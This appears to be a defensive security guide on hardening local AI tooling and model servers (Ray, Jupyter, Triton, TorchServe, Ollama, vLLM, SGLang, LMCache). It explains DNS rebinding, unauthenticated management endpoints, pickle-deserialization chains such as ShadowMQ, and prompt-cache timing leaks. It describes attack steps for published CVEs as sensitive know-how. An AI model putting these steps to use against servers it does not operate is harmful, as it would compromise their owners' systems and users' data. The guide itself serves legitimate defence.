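CISA's instructions could lead an administrator to overlook the machines most at risk. The instructions, as reproduced in cyber.trackr.live's *Ray-Project Ray Code Injection Vulnerability*, make organizations responsible for evaluating each asset's internet exposure. A laptop running Ray on 127.0.0.1 is not exposed to the internet in the usual sense, but the advisory describes exactly this setup as vulnerable.

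### Which defense breaks which step

A local service needs protection from both DNS rebinding and ordinary cross-site requests, which go straight to 127.0.0.1. Several common defenses stop only one of the two. The steps in this table are those of the rebinding attack above.

| Defense | DNS rebinding | Ordinary cross-site request |
|---|---|---|
| Browser limits on local networks | Breaks step 3, if the browser has them and the user doesn't allow the connection | Stops it on the same conditions |
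| Host header check | Breaks step 4 | Doesn't stop it |
| Origin header check against a fixed list | Breaks step 4 if the browser sends the header | Stops it if the browser sends the header |
| Origin header compared with the Host header | Doesn't stop it | Stops it if the browser sends the header |
| CSRF token | Usually doesn't stop it, because the script can read the token in step 5 | Stops it |
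| Required secret token | Breaks step 4 | Stops it |

Checking the Host header is a simple and very effective defense against DNS rebinding. The header contains the hostname from the requested URL, which is still attacker.example after rebinding, so a service that accepts only "localhost" and "127.0.0.1" can refuse the request. The check doesn't stop a cross-site request sent straight to 127.0.0.1, because its Host header contains an accepted name.

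The Origin header names the site whose page made the request. *Browsers and origins*, part of the manual for the NATS messaging system, explains that a web page can't forge this header because the browser sets it, while any other program can leave it out. An Origin check therefore protects against hostile pages but can't replace a login. Browsers also omit the header from many requests that only read data.

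Some services check the Origin header by comparing it with the Host header, and accept the request if the two match. After DNS rebinding, both headers contain attacker.example, so the service accepts the attacker's request.

Jupyter compares the two in this way and also checks the Host header. When it listens only on the local machine, it refuses requests whose Host header contains a name other than the local machine's. Turning on "ServerApp.allow_remote_access" disables this check, and people sometimes do that to get rid of an error behind a proxy. Adding the proxy's name to "ServerApp.local_hostnames" fixes the same error and keeps the check.

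A CSRF token is a random value that a service puts in its own pages and requires in every request that changes something. Other sites can't read the token, so they can't make those requests. But after DNS rebinding, the attacker's script can load one of the service's pages, read the token and send it back.

A required secret token, such as Jupyter's or Ray's, is the strongest of these defenses because the script can't guess it and the service never reveals it to a caller who hasn't logged in. A developer who has already logged in is still protected, since the browser stores the login cookie under "localhost" and doesn't send it to attacker.example. Saglam adds that a token works even if the browser's own rules or a header check fail.

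Browsers have also begun to restrict connections from public websites to local addresses. Chrome's version, Local Network Access, asks the user before allowing such a connection. This could protect every local service, including those whose developers never thought about DNS rebinding. But the protection depends on the browser and on whether the user allows the connection, and according to OSV, browser makers withdrew an earlier attempt.

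Browser support was still uneven in April 2026, when the developers of ComfyUI, an image-generation program, changed it to reject requests that a browser labels as cross-site. In the discussion on GitHub (2026), a ComfyUI developer wrote that the problem didn't affect users of recent Chrome-based browsers, and that the change was meant to give Firefox time to add its own restrictions. The new check doesn't by itself prevent DNS rebinding, because the browser doesn't label a rebound request as cross-site.

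For the team of four, the best combination is a token and a Host check. The token provides most of the protection, and the Host check helps if someone turns the token off.

### Checking a developer's laptop

1. List the listening programs as described earlier, and this time include those on 127.0.0.1. For Ray, look for port 52365 as well as 8265, because Ray's job agent also accepts jobs there. Stop anything that nobody is using.
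2. Run "ray --version" in every Python environment and update any version before 2.54.0, preferably to the newest release. Saglam also recommends checking container images, machines that run automated tests, and files that pin a project to an old version.
3. Turn on the token for Ray and keep Jupyter's. Then request the list of jobs and the list of kernels without a token, and make sure both requests fail.
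4. Test Jupyter's Host check with `curl -i -H "Host: test.example" http://127.0.0.1:8888/api`. The reply should be a 403. The same command without the Host header should return Jupyter's version number.
5. Look for forwarded ports, shared machines and containers, which can each let in more callers than the address 127.0.0.1 suggests.

A forwarded port makes a service on another machine appear on the laptop's 127.0.0.1. If a developer opens an SSH tunnel to the team's Ray cluster, a web page that attacks port 8265 on the laptop reaches the whole cluster. The cluster therefore needs a token even if a tunnel is the only way in, and the developer should close the tunnel after use. Code editors that connect to remote machines can forward ports automatically, so their lists of forwarded ports are worth checking too.

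The command `kubectl port-forward` does the same for services on Kubernetes. Amazon's HyperPod, a service for training models, avoids port forwarding by giving each user an authenticated link to the Ray dashboard, according to AWS's *Ray Dashboard access and remote job submission*.

SSH and kubectl normally accept connections to a forwarded port only from the laptop itself. The options "-g" in SSH and "--address 0.0.0.0" in kubectl open the port to everyone on the same network. A developer who used either one to give a colleague access may have left the cluster open to the whole office. In that case, the list of listening ports shows 0.0.0.0 or an asterisk next to "ssh" or "kubectl".

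On a shared machine, every user can connect to services listening on 127.0.0.1. If one user runs a browser there through a remote desktop, a hostile page in it can attack everyone's services. Host and Origin checks don't stop other users, who can send any headers they like. Each user needs a separate token, stored in a file that only they can read.

Every container port mapping should start with "127.0.0.1:". Jupyter turns off its Host check when it listens on 0.0.0.0, as it usually does in a container, because that setting is normally used to allow access from other machines. The token is then the main protection against DNS rebinding, even if the port mapping is correct. Setting "ServerApp.allow_remote_access" to False in the container turns the check back on, and the developer can still open the notebook at localhost. Step 4 should then return a 403 for the container too.

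## Securing the request and management interfaces of model servers

The four-person team's colleagues only need to send prompts to vLLM and read the answers. Someone else decides which model it runs. Many model servers handle both prompts and model loading in one program, sometimes on one port. Because loading a model can run code, an operator should let far fewer people load models than send prompts.

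### How loading a model runs code

A model is more than its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It can also come with Python code, and reading the weights can itself run code:

- Triton's Python backend serves models written as Python programs, which Triton runs.
- TorchServe packs each model into an archive with the extension .mar. The archive can contain a handler, Python code that processes each request, and PyTorch's security policy for TorchServe confirms that the server executes it.
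- On sites such as Hugging Face, a model's repository can include Python files that define an unusual model. The loading software runs them if the operator allows "remote code".
- Weights stored as a pickle can run code when the server reads them.

Anyone who can choose which model a server loads can often run a program with the server's permissions. They can choose the model by calling the management interface or by writing to the directory the server loads from, so an operator has to protect both.

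Four precautions reduce the risk, though each leaves a gap:

| Precaution | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in safetensors format | Code hidden in the weights | Python files elsewhere in the same repository |
| Remote code turned off | Running Python files from the model's repository | Pickled weights, and bugs in the loading software |
| A fixed list of models | Callers loading something new while the server runs | Files that someone adds before the next restart |
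| A read-only repository | An intruder in the server changing its models | Changes from outside, such as in the storage behind the directory |

Safetensors and the ban on remote code work best together, because a repository can hold safe weights and a dangerous Python file, or the reverse. Some models don't load with remote code off, so people may turn it on without reading the code. Anyone who reads it should keep a local copy of that exact version, since the publisher can change the repository later. None of the four precautions checks what the model was trained to do, so a model that passes all of them may still have been trained to give bad answers.

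The software that loads models can also have flaws. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, reports one that let malicious models run code. It is safer to first try a model from an unknown publisher on a machine with no credentials or private data.

Containers can easily be given write access to the repository by accident. NVIDIA's example command for starting Triton mounts the repository with write access. Adding ":ro" after "/models" makes it read-only. OpenVINO's developers suggest also starting their server's container with "--read-only", which stops the program from changing the container's own files.

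The right settings depend on the server:

| Server | Default | Common mistake | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | Models fixed at start-up; no authentication | Allowing model changes during development and never turning them off | Go back to fixed models, or require a secret for management requests |
| TorchServe 0.11.1 | Tokens required; no new models after start-up | Disabling the tokens, or publishing the container's ports to everyone | Move to another server; until then, keep the tokens and publish ports on 127.0.0.1 only |
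| vLLM | No API key | Setting a key and assuming that it covers every path | A reverse proxy that forwards only chosen paths |
| Ollama | Listens on 127.0.0.1; no authentication | Listening on 0.0.0.0 to share the server | Keep 127.0.0.1 and share it through a proxy with a login |

### Triton's model-control modes

Triton's model-control mode determines whether anyone can change its models while it runs. In the default mode, "none", Triton loads the models in its repository at start-up and refuses later requests to load others. In "explicit" mode, callers can load and unload models through the API. They can also send a new configuration with a load request, so a read-only repository alone doesn't make this mode safe.

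In "poll" mode, Triton rejects load requests but regularly checks the repository and loads whatever has changed. Anyone who can write to the repository may therefore be able to run code without contacting Triton. NVIDIA's *Model Management* advises against polling in production for another reason: Triton might read a model while someone is still copying it.

An operator who needs "explicit" mode can require a secret for some groups of requests and leave predictions open. PyTriton, a Python interface to Triton, lists the groups. The most important to protect are "model-repository", which loads models, and "shared-memory", which was part of the attack described below. The option for HTTP requests takes the form `--http-restricted-api=model-repository,shared-memory:admin-key=SECRET`. Triton's gRPC port needs its own option, `--grpc-restricted-protocol`. Setting only the HTTP option leaves the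 same functions open on port 8001, unless the operator turns gRPC off with `--allow-grpc=false`. Like a Jupyter token passed on the command line, the secret may show up in the process list.

Triton also loads program libraries from its directories for backends, repository agents and caches. NVIDIA warns that adding an untrusted file to any of these directories can lead to code execution, so they need the same protection as the models. The prebuilt container includes an ordinary user account, which the operator selects with "--user triton-server".

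### How an error message could lead to control of Triton

Limiting a server to a fixed list of models doesn't protect it if a prediction request can take it over. The chain of Triton flaws from August 2025 mentioned earlier works this way. The cloud security company Wiz discovered the chain, which combines CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334.

Triton's Python backend has two parts. One handles requests, and the other is a separate process that runs the model's Python code. They exchange data through shared memory, a region of memory that several processes can open if they know its name. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains how a stranger could get into that region:

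1. The attacker sends an oversized request that causes an error. Triton's error message includes the full name of the private region.
2. Triton lets clients register shared memory of their own, which saves sending large inputs over the network. It didn't check whether a region belonged to a client or to Triton itself, so the attacker could register the private one under the leaked name.
3. The attacker then sends prediction requests that use this region for input and output. These can read and change its contents, including the control data that the two processes rely on. Corrupting that data opens several ways to run code.

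Operators should treat Wiz's chain as remote code execution, even though Wiz withheld the details of the last step and wrote only that the flaws could "potentially" give an attacker control. OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) uses similar wording, "might lead to remote code execution". But two contestants in the Pwn2Own hacking competition found another flaw in the same part of Triton, where the Python backend's processes exchange messages. According to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker without credentials could combine that flaw with others to run code as root.

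The attack doesn't require loading a model, so the "none" mode doesn't prevent it. Requiring a secret for the "shared-memory" group should block step 2 on a server that can't be updated immediately. Operators who serve no Python models may also be affected, because several other backends use the Python backend internally. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07, and Wiz recommends updating both the server and the Python backend.

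The same release fixed two flaws that a new employee at the security company Trail of Bits found in their first month. When a web request arrived in many pieces, Triton allocated memory for each piece from a fixed-size area without limiting the total. A request of about 3 MB could crash the server. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* notes that at least one of the bugs was more than five years old.

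The public evidence for CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311 shows only a crash. The researcher built a tool to look for a way to turn the crash into code execution and didn't find one. Trail of Bits still calls code execution a realistic outcome, citing Wiz's work, but Wiz used different flaws. Restricting management requests wouldn't have protected the server, because the faulty code also handled ordinary prediction requests.

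### TorchServe and ShellTorch

TorchServe is a poor choice for new projects because its developers plan no further updates, bug fixes or security patches, according to the notice on its repository. ecosyste.ms recorded the repository as archived in August 2025. A scanner may still report version 0.11.1 as up to date because there is no newer version to install.

TorchServe's best-known security problem, ShellTorch, dates from 2023. Oligo Security found that strangers could run code on a server with default settings, because of three weaknesses:

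- The management interface on port 8081 listened on every network interface and required no credential, although the documentation described it as local.
- A caller could register a model from a web address. TorchServe had a list of permitted addresses, but by default the list allowed all of them, so the caller could choose a model on their own server. This was CVE-2023-43654. Making a server fetch an address of the attacker's choice is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).
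- A model could include a settings file in YAML, a text format, and TorchServe read it with a library that could run code in the process (CVE-2022-1471).

Replacing the YAML library would not have been enough to prevent remote code execution, because TorchServe also runs the handler code supplied with a model. The server's security therefore depends mainly on preventing unauthorized users from registering models.

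MITRE's *CVE-2023-43654* lists TorchServe versions before 0.8.2 as affected, so a version check will treat 0.8.2 as safe. Oligo says this release only added a warning about unrestricted addresses. Under PyTorch's policy for 0.11.1, models can still be loaded from any address unless the operator sets "allowed_urls". As with Ray, someone reading the database could conclude that upgrading is enough, when the operator still has to make the fix.

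The pattern in "allowed_urls" should be as narrow as possible and name the team's own storage bucket. Oligo's example permits everything under s3.amazonaws.com, Amazon's storage service, though Oligo advises readers to substitute their own addresses. A server that uses the example unchanged will accept models from other Amazon customers, including an attacker who opens an account.

Later releases have much better defaults. TorchServe 0.11.1 listens on 127.0.0.1, doesn't let callers register or delete models after start-up, and requires tokens. PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API* describes separate keys for predictions and management, so a user who can send inputs can't also load models. Both keys expire after 60 minutes by default, which probably explains why some people turn the tokens off. Increasing "token_expiration_min" is a safer way to avoid the interruptions. As with Jupyter,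 an option in the start command, "--disable-token-auth", can override the configuration file.

TorchServe's container image makes the prediction, management and metrics ports available to the host by default, so the earlier advice to start each port mapping with "127.0.0.1:" applies here. PyTorch warns that a container doesn't guarantee isolation from an untrusted .mar file.

### Ollama has no login

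Ollama's local API requires no authentication, and the operator can't turn any on. The API keys described in its documentation are for Ollama's online service at ollama.com and don't protect the operator's own server on port 11434.

Once the owner has signed in to Ollama, the local server authenticates requests for Ollama's cloud models on their behalf, including requests that come through the local API. A stranger who can reach the port could therefore probably use cloud models at the owner's expense.

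An Ollama server usually becomes exposed when someone changes its default address by setting OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, or publishes the container's port. A team that wants to share a server should leave it on 127.0.0.1 and put a reverse proxy that requires a login in front of it. The proxy should forward prompts but refuse requests to download, upload or delete models.

Ollama can download models from anyone's registry. The registry gives each model file a digest, a 64-character string that is supposed to be calculated from the file's contents, and Ollama used this string as the file's name on disk. According to MITRE's *CVE-2024-37032*, versions before 0.1.34 didn't check the digest's format. A malicious registry could send a file path instead of a digest and overwrite files outside the model directory.

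An attacker who could reach the API only had to tell the Ollama server to download a model from the attacker's registry. Ollama never had to run the model. Wiz's *Probllama* explains that the standard Linux installation listened only on the local machine, which greatly reduced the risk. In the Docker image, Ollama listened on 0.0.0.0 and ran as root, so anyone who could reach the port could overwrite system files and run code. Wiz also has a method for attacking servers that don't run as root, but hasn't published it.

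Ollama's developers wrote a fix about four hours after Wiz reported the flaw and released it three days later. Updating removes this flaw but does not add a login, so anyone who can reach the server can still use all its other functions.

### What vLLM's API key covers

vLLM's API key applies to paths that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere. In vLLM 0.20 it covered only /v1, so an operator should check the guide for the installed version. These are some of the paths that current versions leave open even when the operator has set a key:

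| Path | What a caller without the key can do |
|---|---|
| /invocations | Use the model, just as through the protected paths |
| /pause, /abort_requests | Stop the server from answering, or cancel other people's requests |
| /update_weights | Change the model's weights |
| /version, /health, /load | Read basic information about the server |
| /collective_rpc, in development mode only | Call internal functions of the engine that runs the model |

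The team of four's vLLM server returned a 401 when they requested /v1/models from outside. But when they now request /version from the phone hotspot, it returns the version number. The unprotected paths are therefore reachable from the internet, and a stranger can use the team's GPUs through /invocations without a key.

vLLM's developers recommend a reverse proxy, which blocks these paths if it forwards only requests to the paths users need. For this team, those are `/v1/chat/completions` and `/v1/models`. The team starts vLLM with `--host 127.0.0.1` on the same machine as the proxy, so that nobody can bypass the proxy, and then repeats the request for `/version`, which should now fail.

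Forwarding everything under /v1 would be simpler but riskier, because that prefix can include an endpoint for loading LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. The endpoint is off unless the operator has turned on two settings. If it is on, the same API key covers prompts and adapters, so anyone who can query the model can also change its behavior. vLLM's developers call loading adapters this way insecure and advise limiting it to administrators.

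Some optional features deserve the same caution:

- Setting VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE to 1 turns on the development paths. vLLM's guide calls /collective_rpc "extremely dangerous", and nobody should use this mode on a server that others can reach.
- Endpoint plugins add new paths to the server. The key doesn't protect those outside its four prefixes, and a plugin can even replace one of vLLM's own paths. vLLM loads only the endpoint plugins that the operator names.
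- The option "--tool-server demo" can give the model a Python interpreter. A prompt can then cause code to run, because the model writes the code and the interpreter executes it in a container. By default, that container may be able to reach the internal network.

When a model accepts images, users can put a web address in the prompt instead of a file, and vLLM downloads whatever is there. This also allows SSRF, because a malicious user could give an internal address, such as that of the cloud's metadata service, which often holds credentials for the machine. The attacker may be a legitimate user with a key. The option `--allowed-media-domains` limits downloads to named sites, and setting `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS` to 0 stops a permitted site from redirecting vLLM elsewhere.

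### Recent flaws in vLLM and SGLang

Even with every management path closed, a model server must accept requests from users, and the code that handles them has bugs too. SGLang, another language model server, had a serious one in October 2026. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes a function for evaluating filters that could run a caller's input as Python code. Versions 0.5.10 through 0.5.22 are affected.

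NEAR AI, which runs models for customers, disclosed in November that an attacker had broken into one of its servers through a remote code execution flaw in SGLang. The disclosure came about three weeks after OffSeq's entry, but the timing alone doesn't show that it was the same flaw.

According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder moved from that server to an internal system and downloaded account details for about 100 users. They also retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents. On November 8 they could have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including those in "confidential mode". Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data from others on the same machine, but the program that answers a prompt must still be able to read it, so an intruder who controls that program can read it too.

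Two other recent flaws only make a server unavailable. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes how a caller without credentials could exhaust a vLLM server's memory through its support for Nemotron-VL, a family of models that accept images. *CVE-2026-112082* (OffSeq, 2026) covers a similar denial of service in SGLang's scheduler.

Trail of Bits' two crashes have a severity score of 9.8, the same as the ShellTorch flaw that let strangers load models, so the scores don't separate crashes from code execution. The effects in this table are the ones that researchers have shown or described:

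| Server | Flaw | Effect | Affected versions | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchServe | CVE-2023-43654 | Code execution | Before 0.8.2, according to MITRE | Set "allowed_urls" in every version |
| Ollama | CVE-2024-37032 | Code execution | Before 0.1.34 | Update to 0.1.34 or later |
| Triton | CVE-2025-23319, 23320 and 23334 | Probable code execution when combined | Before 25.07 | Update to 25.07 or later |
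| Triton | CVE-2025-23310 and 23311 | Crash | 25.06 and earlier | Update to 25.07 or later |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-111391 | Code execution | 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 | Install a later release that lists the fix |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-112082 | Denial of service | Up to 0.5.19 | Install a later release that lists the fix |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-116177 | Denial of service | 0.10.2 to 0.24.x | Update to 0.25.0 or later |

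Someone who moved SGLang from 0.5.19 to 0.5.20 because of the denial of service would still have the code execution flaw.

### What valid requests can do to other users

Requests from different users may each be harmless but cause a failure together, because model servers process many requests at once and reuse work between them. For example, servers keep intermediate results for text they have already processed in the KV cache and can reuse them for later requests. A mistake in this sharing can affect a user whose own request was normal.

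In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched for such mistakes in vLLM and SGLang by fuzzing, which means sending a program large numbers of varied inputs and watching for failures. Their fuzzer, GRIEF, varies a whole timetable of requests, including when each one starts, how long it is and whether the client cancels it, whereas a typical fuzzer varies one input at a time. GRIEF favors timetables that put the server under unusual strain.

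A language model's output can vary slightly even without a bug, so GRIEF replays a suspicious timetable before reporting one. It finds the first word fragment, or token, where the two outputs differ. GRIEF dismisses the difference if the model gave both tokens almost equal probability, but treats it as a real fault if the original token was very unlikely in the replay.

The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours at a time with a small model and found 15 potential vulnerabilities. The servers' developers had confirmed ten of them, and two had CVE numbers. The paper's breakdown by type covers only 13:

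| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output or broken separation between requests | 5 | 2 | 7 of 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |

None of these types involves running an attacker's code. The attacker is an ordinary client who sends only valid requests, so requiring an API key does not stop an attacker who has one.

The wrong outputs are the most worrying because nothing appears to have failed. In one test, a model running alone correctly answered 87 to a school arithmetic problem. When a particular kind of request ran at the same time, the model answered 63 in all ten trials, with fluent reasoning that left out one of the numbers. The attacker couldn't choose the wrong answer, though. Changing the text of the interfering request didn't change the corrupted output.

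In the slowdown test, eight clients used a vLLM server normally and waited a median of 12 milliseconds for the first token. A ninth client then sent the same valid request repeatedly, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds, and the rest received nothing. The server reported no error, so a monitor that checks only whether it is running would have missed the outage. Service returned to normal when the ninth client stopped.

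GRIEF found a crash in SGLang in about two minutes. The crash required several adapters to be in use at the same time, and replaying the 53 recorded events crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

These results come from the researchers' own servers and don't show that anyone has attacked a public service this way. A busy server could also trigger the same bugs by accident.

A shared cache can also leak information without such a bug. vLLM answers faster when it has recently processed a prompt that began with the same text, so one user can test a guess at the start of another's prompt by timing the reply. vLLM's guide cites research in which eight tokens were enough to tell a correct guess from a wrong one almost perfectly. Giving each user or group a secret "cache_salt" value prevents cache sharing between them, but makes responses somewhat slower.

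vLLM's developers don't regard a salt as a complete barrier, and they recommend a separate server for each group that must be isolated from the others. The team of four can reasonably share one server with their colleagues. They should still limit how much a single request can demand, since vLLM by default lets one request ask for up to 16,384 separate answers. Setting VLLM_MAX_N_SEQUENCES to 64 or 128, as the guide suggests, would rarely inconvenience anyone. Their monitoring should also send a short test prompt every few minutes and raise an alarm if the first token is slow to arrive.

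## Securing the channels between a model server's own processes

The reverse proxy that the team of four put in front of vLLM protects only vLLM's web interface. A model server may also open ports that its own processes use to exchange work and data. Users don't need these ports, and an API key doesn't cover them. On several popular servers, a single message to such a port was enough to run code.

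### Why one model needs several processes

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, so it doesn't fit on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. The server can split each layer across several GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism. If one machine has too few GPUs, the model has to span several machines.

Large services may also process the prompt and generate the answer on different machines, because the first takes a lot of computation at once and the second depends more on fast memory.

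A model server's processes constantly send each other messages. A scheduler sends the others instructions on which requests to handle next. GPUs that share a layer exchange partial results as tensors (arrays of numbers). The machine that processes a prompt sends the resulting KV cache to the machine that generates the answer. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, this cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens produces about 3.3 GB.

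Slow transfers delay answers, so developers built these channels for speed. SGLang's *Environment Variables* lists settings for two kinds of channel. RDMA, which lets one machine write directly into another's memory, moves most of the cached data, and ZeroMQ carries smaller messages between machines.

Pickle suited the smaller messages because it can serialize almost any Python object without a predefined format. The Python library for ZeroMQ, pyzmq, has a recv_pyobj function that receives and unpickles a message in one call. Since unpickling can run code, anyone who can send such a message can control the process that reads it. The developers expected only the server's own processes to connect, so they didn't add a login.

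### How an outsider can reach them

On a single machine, these channels can stay on 127.0.0.1. A server that spans several machines has to use the network, and some software then listens on every interface. For example, SGLang's server for generating images and video started a message broker on port 30001 by default, one above its web port. Orca Security, a cloud security company, found that SGLang had a setting for the broker's address but ignored it.

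An operator can also expose an internal channel by copying an official example. In the same part of SGLang, the socket where the scheduler receives messages used the address the operator set for the web interface. The default was 127.0.0.1, but Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* points out that every serving example in the installation guide used 0.0.0.0. The official Docker Compose file also put the container directly on the host's network, where port mappings don't limit what others can reach. An operator who copied these examples to share only the web interface with colleagues therefore exposed the scheduler too.

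Many clusters have a flat network, in which every machine can connect to every other. An intruder who gets into a notebook server can then reach a model server's internal ports without passing a firewall.

Some processes are vulnerable through the connections they make to other machines, which a list of listening ports doesn't show. In vLLM's older engine, V0, the secondary machines connected to the primary one and unpickled what it sent, so an intruder on the primary machine could take over the rest. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), an attacker elsewhere on the network could also redirect the connection to their own machine. LMDeploy, another model server, had a similar weakness, because a web request could specify which machine it connected to.

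### ShadowMQ

In 2024, Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models, was using recv_pyobj on a ZeroMQ socket that was open to the network and had no login. Meta patched the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, that October by replacing pickle with JSON. BeyondMachines' *ShadowMQ exploit pattern reported in major AI frameworks enables remote code execution* adds that Meta used Pydantic, a library that checks whether data has the expected fields and types. The pyzmq developers added warnings about using recv_pyobj with untrusted data.

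Oligo then looked at other model servers and found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server, and the same weakness in Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project. Developers had copied some of the code from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed code from both projects. Oligo called the pattern ShadowMQ.

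Oligo first noticed the problem in Llama Stack, but the copying it traced starts with vLLM. Several teams could also easily have chosen the same convenient function independently. The published evidence therefore doesn't show that the Llama Stack flaw was the root cause of the others, although The Hacker News describes it that way.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to production model servers. It recognized the sockets by the greeting ZeroMQ sends when a connection opens. The greeting doesn't show whether the program serves models or uses pickle, so the number of vulnerable servers is unknown.

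| Project | CVE | When an attacker can reach the flaw | Repair | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | The ZeroMQ socket is open to the network | JSON, October 2024 | Yes |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | The V0 engine splits a model across several machines | None for V0; V1 replaced it | From 0.10.0 |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | The attacker can send to its ZeroMQ socket | Signed messages, version 0.18.2 | Yes, while the key stays secret |
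| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | The attacker can send to its ZeroMQ socket | msgpack, a compact data format | Yes |
| SGLang | None for Oligo's original finding | The attacker can send to its ZeroMQ socket | Partial changes | No |
| Sarathi-Serve | None | The attacker can send to its ZeroMQ socket | None when Oligo published | No |

The vLLM flaw was only partly fixed, although Oligo's timeline lists it as fixed. vLLM's developers decided not to repair the V0 engine because the change would have been "fairly invasive" and few people used the affected setup. They had already switched the default in version 0.8.0 to the V1 engine, which doesn't have the flaw. Someone who turned V0 back on in version 0.8 or 0.9 would still be vulnerable. The affected range ends at 0.10.0, so current versions are safe from this flaw.

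The same pattern has since appeared in other projects. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) describes it in KTransformers, whose scheduler listened on all interfaces. Averlon's *CVE-2026-49121* describes it in AITER, a library for AMD's GPUs, in a file with the same name as the vulnerable one in vLLM, which suggests, but doesn't prove, copying. A team considering a less familiar model server can search its source code for "recv_pyobj" and "pickle.loads". A match isn't necessarily a flaw, but it's worth checking who can supply the data.

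### SGLang's unfinished repair

SGLang is the hardest of these projects to judge, because its developers have been removing pickle piece by piece. Orca counted more than 20 places in the code that unpickled data. Researchers reported four flaws in its internal channels in 2026:

| Flaw | Optional feature | Where it listened | Known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-3059 | Image and video generation (broker) | All interfaces | Fixed in 0.5.10 |
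| CVE-2026-3060 | A separate encoder that sends data over ZeroMQ | All interfaces | Fixed in 0.5.10 |
| CVE-2026-7301 | Image and video generation (scheduler) | The address set with "--host" | No patch in May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-14890 | Backup for expert parallelism, which spreads parts of a model over many GPUs | An address that other machines can reach | No patch in July 2026 |

Orca's report on the first two flaws lists no fix, but CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, later named 0.5.10 as the fixed version. Operators need a later version, though, because 0.5.10 has the October 2026 code execution flaw described earlier.

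CERT/CC had received no statement from SGLang's developers about the scheduler flaw when Cullen (2026) wrote its advisory. For the backup flaw, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) recommends setting SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC to false in SGLang's environ.py file. In July, SGLang's processes still used pickle by default to communicate with each other, although the developers had begun moving to msgpack.

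SGLang 1.0.0 came out on December 4, 2026, according to LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026). Its current list of environment variables doesn't include the pickle setting. The developers may have finished the move to msgpack, or they may not document the setting. In either case, an operator should check the release notes for the CVE numbers and keep the internal ports closed to other machines.

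### Mooncake

vLLM can use Mooncake to move KV cache between machines, which lets it process prompts and generate answers on separate machines. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (March 2025) reported that vLLM's Mooncake integration unpickled messages from the network. Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* explains that the integration opened its sockets on all network interfaces, so operators couldn't restrict it to a private network.

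Six weeks later, vLLM's developers disclosed a second flaw of the same kind, CVE-2025-32444. It affects versions from 0.6.5 until the fix in 0.8.5, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2025-42* (2025). Installations that don't use Mooncake aren't vulnerable. OSV also lists 0.8.5 as fixing the flaw described earlier, in which a vLLM component ignored its private address.

Updating vLLM doesn't update Mooncake, which has its own flaws and version numbers. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-103764* (2026) lists a critical Mooncake flaw from October 2026 in which the program uses a memory address that an attacker may be able to influence (an untrusted pointer).

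### LMCache and a format that only looked safe

LMCache stores KV cache so that model servers can reuse it. In multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate server, and vLLM's worker processes connect to it over ZeroMQ, by default on port 5555. LMCache can also run inside a vLLM process, in which case it doesn't open this vulnerable port.

LMCache's messages used msgpack, which normally holds only data such as numbers, text and lists. But msgpack also lets developers define extension types for other data, and LMCache passed data of one such type to pickle. A reviewer who saw msgpack in the code could reasonably have thought the channel was safe. The server unpickled the data while reading the message's arguments, before it checked the message's type.

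The security company JFrog disclosed this flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on October 7, 2026, before a fix was available. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that LMCache listens only on the local machine by default. But its example Kubernetes file made it listen on every interface, and the official container ran it as root.

LMCache's developers have since fixed the flaw. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists versions from 0.3.9 to before 0.5.6 as affected. Test releases of 0.5.6 are also vulnerable, so operators need the final release, which replaces pickle with a list of permitted data types. The developers also changed the examples to listen on 127.0.0.1 and stopped running the containers as root. The new version changes the message format, so old and new processes may not be able to read each other's messages, and it's safest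 to update them all together.

LMCache's ports may still be unsafe to expose after the fix. On October 6, a GitHub user filed six other reports alleging that strangers can read other customers' cached data and run commands through several of LMCache's network services. Nobody had confirmed the reports when The Hacker News covered them.

Teams that use LMCache in multiprocess mode also need vLLM 0.30.0 or later. In older versions, a malformed "cache_salt" (the value recommended earlier for separating users' caches) could crash the engine, though it doesn't let anyone run code.

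### Comparing the repairs

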